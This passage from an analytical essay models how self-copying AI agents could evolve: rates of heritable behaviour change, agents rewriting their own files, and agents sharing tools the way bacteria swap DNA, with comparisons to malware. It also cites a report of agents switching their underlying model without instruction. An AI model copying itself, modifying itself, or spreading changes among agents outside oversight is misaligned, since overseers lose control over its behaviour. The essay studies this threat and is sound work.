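If an agent is copied once a day and each copy has a 1 percent chance of an inherited change in behaviour, such changes occur every 100 days on average. Treating every copy as a step in the evolution of behaviour would therefore overestimate the pace a hundredfold. About 37 percent of lines would go 100 days without a change, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More generally, let T be the copying interval, p the share of copies with a new saved change, and q the share of those changes that alter behaviour. The average interval is then

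T / (p × q)

The copies of a purely polymorphic program all look different, but none carries a heritable change in behaviour, so p × q = 0. The interval grows without limit as p × q approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite, even if the program copies itself every second.

A population of N separate lines produces changes N times as fast as a single line. With 1,000 lines, the agents in our example would produce ten heritable changes in behaviour a day.

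Most of these would not be improvements. If one in 20 helped the agents survive (another invented number), the population would gain a helpful change every two days on average, but any one line would gain one only every 2,000 days. A line with a helpful change could gradually replace the others, but copying alone can't combine helpful changes from different lines.

### Agents can change without copying themselves

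A bacterium normally passes on the genes it was born with, but an agent can rewrite its files while it is running. Its next copy will inherit the changes, which could include a new tool. This resembles the old idea, usually associated with Lamarck, that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools while it works. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that the testing company Irregular observed agents changing the model they run on without being told to. Copies would inherit such a change only if the agent had saved it.

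The copying interval may therefore tell us little about how quickly an agent's behaviour changes. Suppose that a running agent saves two changes a day and that one in ten alters behaviour. These numbers are invented too. The average interval between heritable changes in behaviour is

1 / (2 × 0.1) = 5 days

The interval is the same whether the agent copies itself every day or once a year. But if an agent rarely copies itself, selection has few copies to act on. The agent might make 73 such changes in a year, some good and some bad, and its copy would inherit all of them.

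Malware can also change while it runs, but Conficker's updates came from people, and PROMPTFLUX was never finished. Agents that keep notes routinely save changes between tasks.

### Agents can pass changes to each other

An agent could also send a useful note or tool to an agent that is not its descendant. Bacteria similarly exchange small rings of DNA, which can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. Researchers have already built this kind of exchange into systems that improve agents. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes combining agents from different lineages after comparing how they handle the same task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a system that pools two parents' code changes and test results so that each can learn from the other's experience.

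Sharing can spread a change much faster than selection can. Suppose one agent in a population of 1,000 has a better tool, and every agent with the tool gives it to one other agent a day. The number of agents with the tool doubles daily, so all 1,000 could have it after ten days. If agents never shared the tool, but those with it left 10 percent more surviving copies per generation, they would need about 72 generations to make up half the population. At one generation a day, that is more than two months.

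Sharing also lets agents combine changes from different lines. If one agent has a better search tool and another has better instructions, they can exchange them, and both will have both improvements the same day. A family tree based only on who copied whom would not show this, just as a tree of the LockBit family would not show the origin of the Conti code in LockBit Green.

Malware has exchanged material too, but Conficker's copies passed each other updates that came from its developers, and macro viruses combined with each other only by accident. An AI agent could choose what to share with another agent, which could test the material before using it or adapt it to its own tools.

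A change that spreads by sharing need not help the agents that receive it. For example, a note with the advice "forward this to every agent you meet" could spread like a chain letter, even if following it wasted agents' time and made them easier to detect.
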